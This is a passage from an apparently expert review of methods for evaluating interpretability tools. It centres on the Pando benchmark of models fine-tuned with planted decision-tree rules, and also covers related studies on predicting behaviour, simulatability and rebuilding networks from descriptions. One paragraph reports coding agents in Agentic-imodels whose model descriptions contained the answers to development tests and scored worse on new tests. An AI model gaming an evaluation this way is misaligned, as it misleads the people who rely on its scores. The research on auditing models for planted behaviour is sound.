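When a model's explanation of its decision is faithful, reading it works better than any tool. Without a faithful explanation, only the two gradient-based methods clearly help, beating the control by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each word of the input, and RelP refines this by changing the rules for passing the signal back through the network.

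The other tools made little difference or gave slightly worse results than no tool. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they make most likely. The SAE agent received text descriptions of the most influential features, and circuit tracing gave a graph of how features affect one another.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools' scores depend on. Whether a property belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for plain gradients, and at most about 2% for the logit lens and the SAE methods. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which property was being scored. For instance, it flagged a car's condition whether or not the condition affected the decision.

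The task suits gradients unusually well. Every relevant variable appears in the input as a labelled word or number, and the goal is to find which of them the output depends on, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. A gradient over input words would be less useful for a model whose decision depended on something it had to infer.

The SAEs, however, came from the original Gemma and might miss whatever fine-tuning added. How a model is trained can also affect the logit lens's results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the car models on the same rules with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most.

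### How strong is the control?

The control agent doesn't use all the information in the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that agree with all ten decisions, and has them vote on each new input. Without looking inside the network, it scored 77.1% on models without explanations, 76.3% on faithful ones and 78.5% on unfaithful ones.

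That is about as good as plain gradients. RelP is ahead by 2.6 and 3.1 points in the first two cases, but by only 0.2 when explanations are unfaithful. The program has an advantage because it uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which the agents don't know. Still, it seems that someone who correctly guesses the form of the rule could get most of the improvement over the control without access to the network's internals.

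RelP's advantage is clearer when the task is to name the properties in the rule. Zhong and colleagues score this by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing properties. On models without explanations, RelP scored 78%, the voting program 68% and the control 62%. So gradients provide information about the rule, but some of it doesn't improve the predictions.

Part of the loss comes from the small number of examples. A tree with four properties has 16 possible endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six of them unseen. RelP predicted 61% of decisions on these models and the control predicted 57%, while guessing would get about 50%. With three examples, RelP's lead over the control was about ten points on average, and it shrank as the number of examples rose towards 50.

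These gains are less impressive than they look because a real auditor can usually run a model far more than ten times. But even a thousand random inputs may miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. An auditor would then need a tool that suggests which inputs to try, and Pando doesn't test that because it gives everyone the same random inputs.

### Does a good prediction mean a recovered tree?

For the simplest trees, it nearly does. One model that made decisions about cars output yes only below a certain fuel economy. Among the ten examples, the highest fuel economy with a yes was 30 miles per gallon and the lowest with a no was 35, so any cutoff from 30 to 34 fits. The agent chose 32 and correctly predicted 97% of new decisions. It had identified the right property and direction, but the exact cutoff couldn't be determined from those ten examples.

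With larger trees, an agent can predict fairly well with the wrong rule. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, the planted tree used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The agent concluded that the model approved white cars with front-wheel drive and used no other features. Predictions from this rule were right 75% of the time, although it left out horsepower.

Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on a single model whose tree used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. These were the results:

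| Run | Properties in the agent's rule | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 76% |
| 2 | Interior, price, fuel economy | 87% |
| 3 | Interior, condition, drivetrain | 47% |
| 4 | Fuel economy | 57% |
| 5 | Interior, price | 77% |

No run found the planted tree. The most accurate rule left out horsepower and relied on price, which the tree doesn't use. Equation-discovery programs make the same mistake when they fit data accurately with irrelevant variables. Results differed so much between runs that a single run is weak evidence about a tool, though averages over 240 models vary much less.

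Even a perfect score would not prove that the agent had found the tree. A rule that is wrong for 1% of inputs would still get all 90 predictions right about 40% of the time.

Pando could also report a recovery rate, because every model comes with its planted tree. Software can always decide whether two such trees are equivalent, but it can't always do this for formulas. Someone would have to translate the agents' sentences into code and allow some tolerance for the cutoffs, but that seems much easier than agreeing on when two circuits match.

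But recovering the tree would still not mean recovering a mechanism. The tree specifies which decision goes with which input, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models compute it as a tree. Two networks that reached the same decisions by different steps would have the same answer key, just as insertion sort and selection sort return the same sorted list. In this respect, Pando is closer to equation discovery than to InterpBench, which scores the individual edges of a circuit.

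Casper's second challenge shows how much a planted function can differ from what a network learns. A small transformer had to sort pairs of numbers into two classes using a complicated function with several conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but didn't find the function, and argued that extracting it from the model was infeasible. The network seemed to label each point by interpolating between nearby ones. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. If their explanation was right, a grader who scored it against the planted code would have wrongly rejected it.

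### Behaviour that nobody planted

Scoring by prediction doesn't require a planted rule, so researchers can also use it on ordinary models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in language models' responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

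An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The control agent saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Other agents could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved predictions over the control. This held for both target models and for all three language models used as the predictor.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. One tool did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The logit lens had a similar problem in Pando, but here it can't be a side effect of fine-tuning. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so the result doesn't show whether gradients would help. They also excluded ablation and other interventions, because changing the model's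 internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict.

### Scoring well without explaining anything

A predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a predictor that was given only the task and the class names scored above 70%, presumably because it tended to misclassify the same texts. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly.

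Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem. An "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for scored higher than all the real explanation methods, though it conveyed nothing about how the classifier worked.

Systems that optimize for such a score may find similar shortcuts. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), coding agents designed models whose printed descriptions were supposed to help a language model answer questions about the models. Some of the descriptions contained the answers to the development tests, and some models scored much lower on new tests. An agent in Pando can't do this because it has to write its rule without seeing the new inputs the rule will be applied to.

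### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

An explanation could also be used to rebuild the network. Mehta, Singh and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of small transformers directly in code, without training, for 13 algorithmic tasks such as sorting digits and finding greatest common divisors. Claude then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A new session had to rebuild the network from only the task and the description.

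The networks rebuilt from all 13 descriptions answered all 2,000 new examples per task correctly and had, on average, 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. In a control without descriptions, the average was 2,043 times as many. For an original with 166 parameters, a typical size, those ratios correspond to about 290 and 340,000 parameters.

The control networks were also 100% accurate, since Claude already knows how to sort digits, so accuracy can't be used to judge the descriptions. The networks' sizes suggest that the descriptions conveyed the original design and not just the task. But nobody asked Claude to make the control networks small, which may explain part of the huge difference in size. A better control would be to ask Claude for the smallest possible network without describing one, or to give it a description of a different network for the same task.

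The descriptions were also long compared with what they described. Two hundred words for 166 parameters is more than one word per parameter, so a description could include most of the design without summarizing much.

Four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, are a more informative test because the networks make mistakes on them. The rebuilt networks' errors correlated with the originals' at 0.74, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. A description that carries over a network's particular mistakes must contain something specific to that network. Zhang used the same idea to test the IOI circuit, which reproduced few of GPT-2's errors.

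These results don't show that a language model could explain a network trained in the ordinary way. Claude designed the networks itself, mostly from textbook algorithms, and wrote each description from the code that sets the weights. A trained network has no such code, and finding its algorithm without it is the hard part of interpretability. A trained network may also use a messy mixture of methods, or interpolate as Casper's transformer seemed to, and then there may be no 200-word description accurate enough to rebuild it from.

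The test would still be useful for trained networks if the describer could use only the weights and activations. The control's perfect accuracy shows that matching outputs wouldn't be enough, so the rebuilt network would also have to make the same mistakes as the original and respond the same way when a researcher swaps corresponding internal values.
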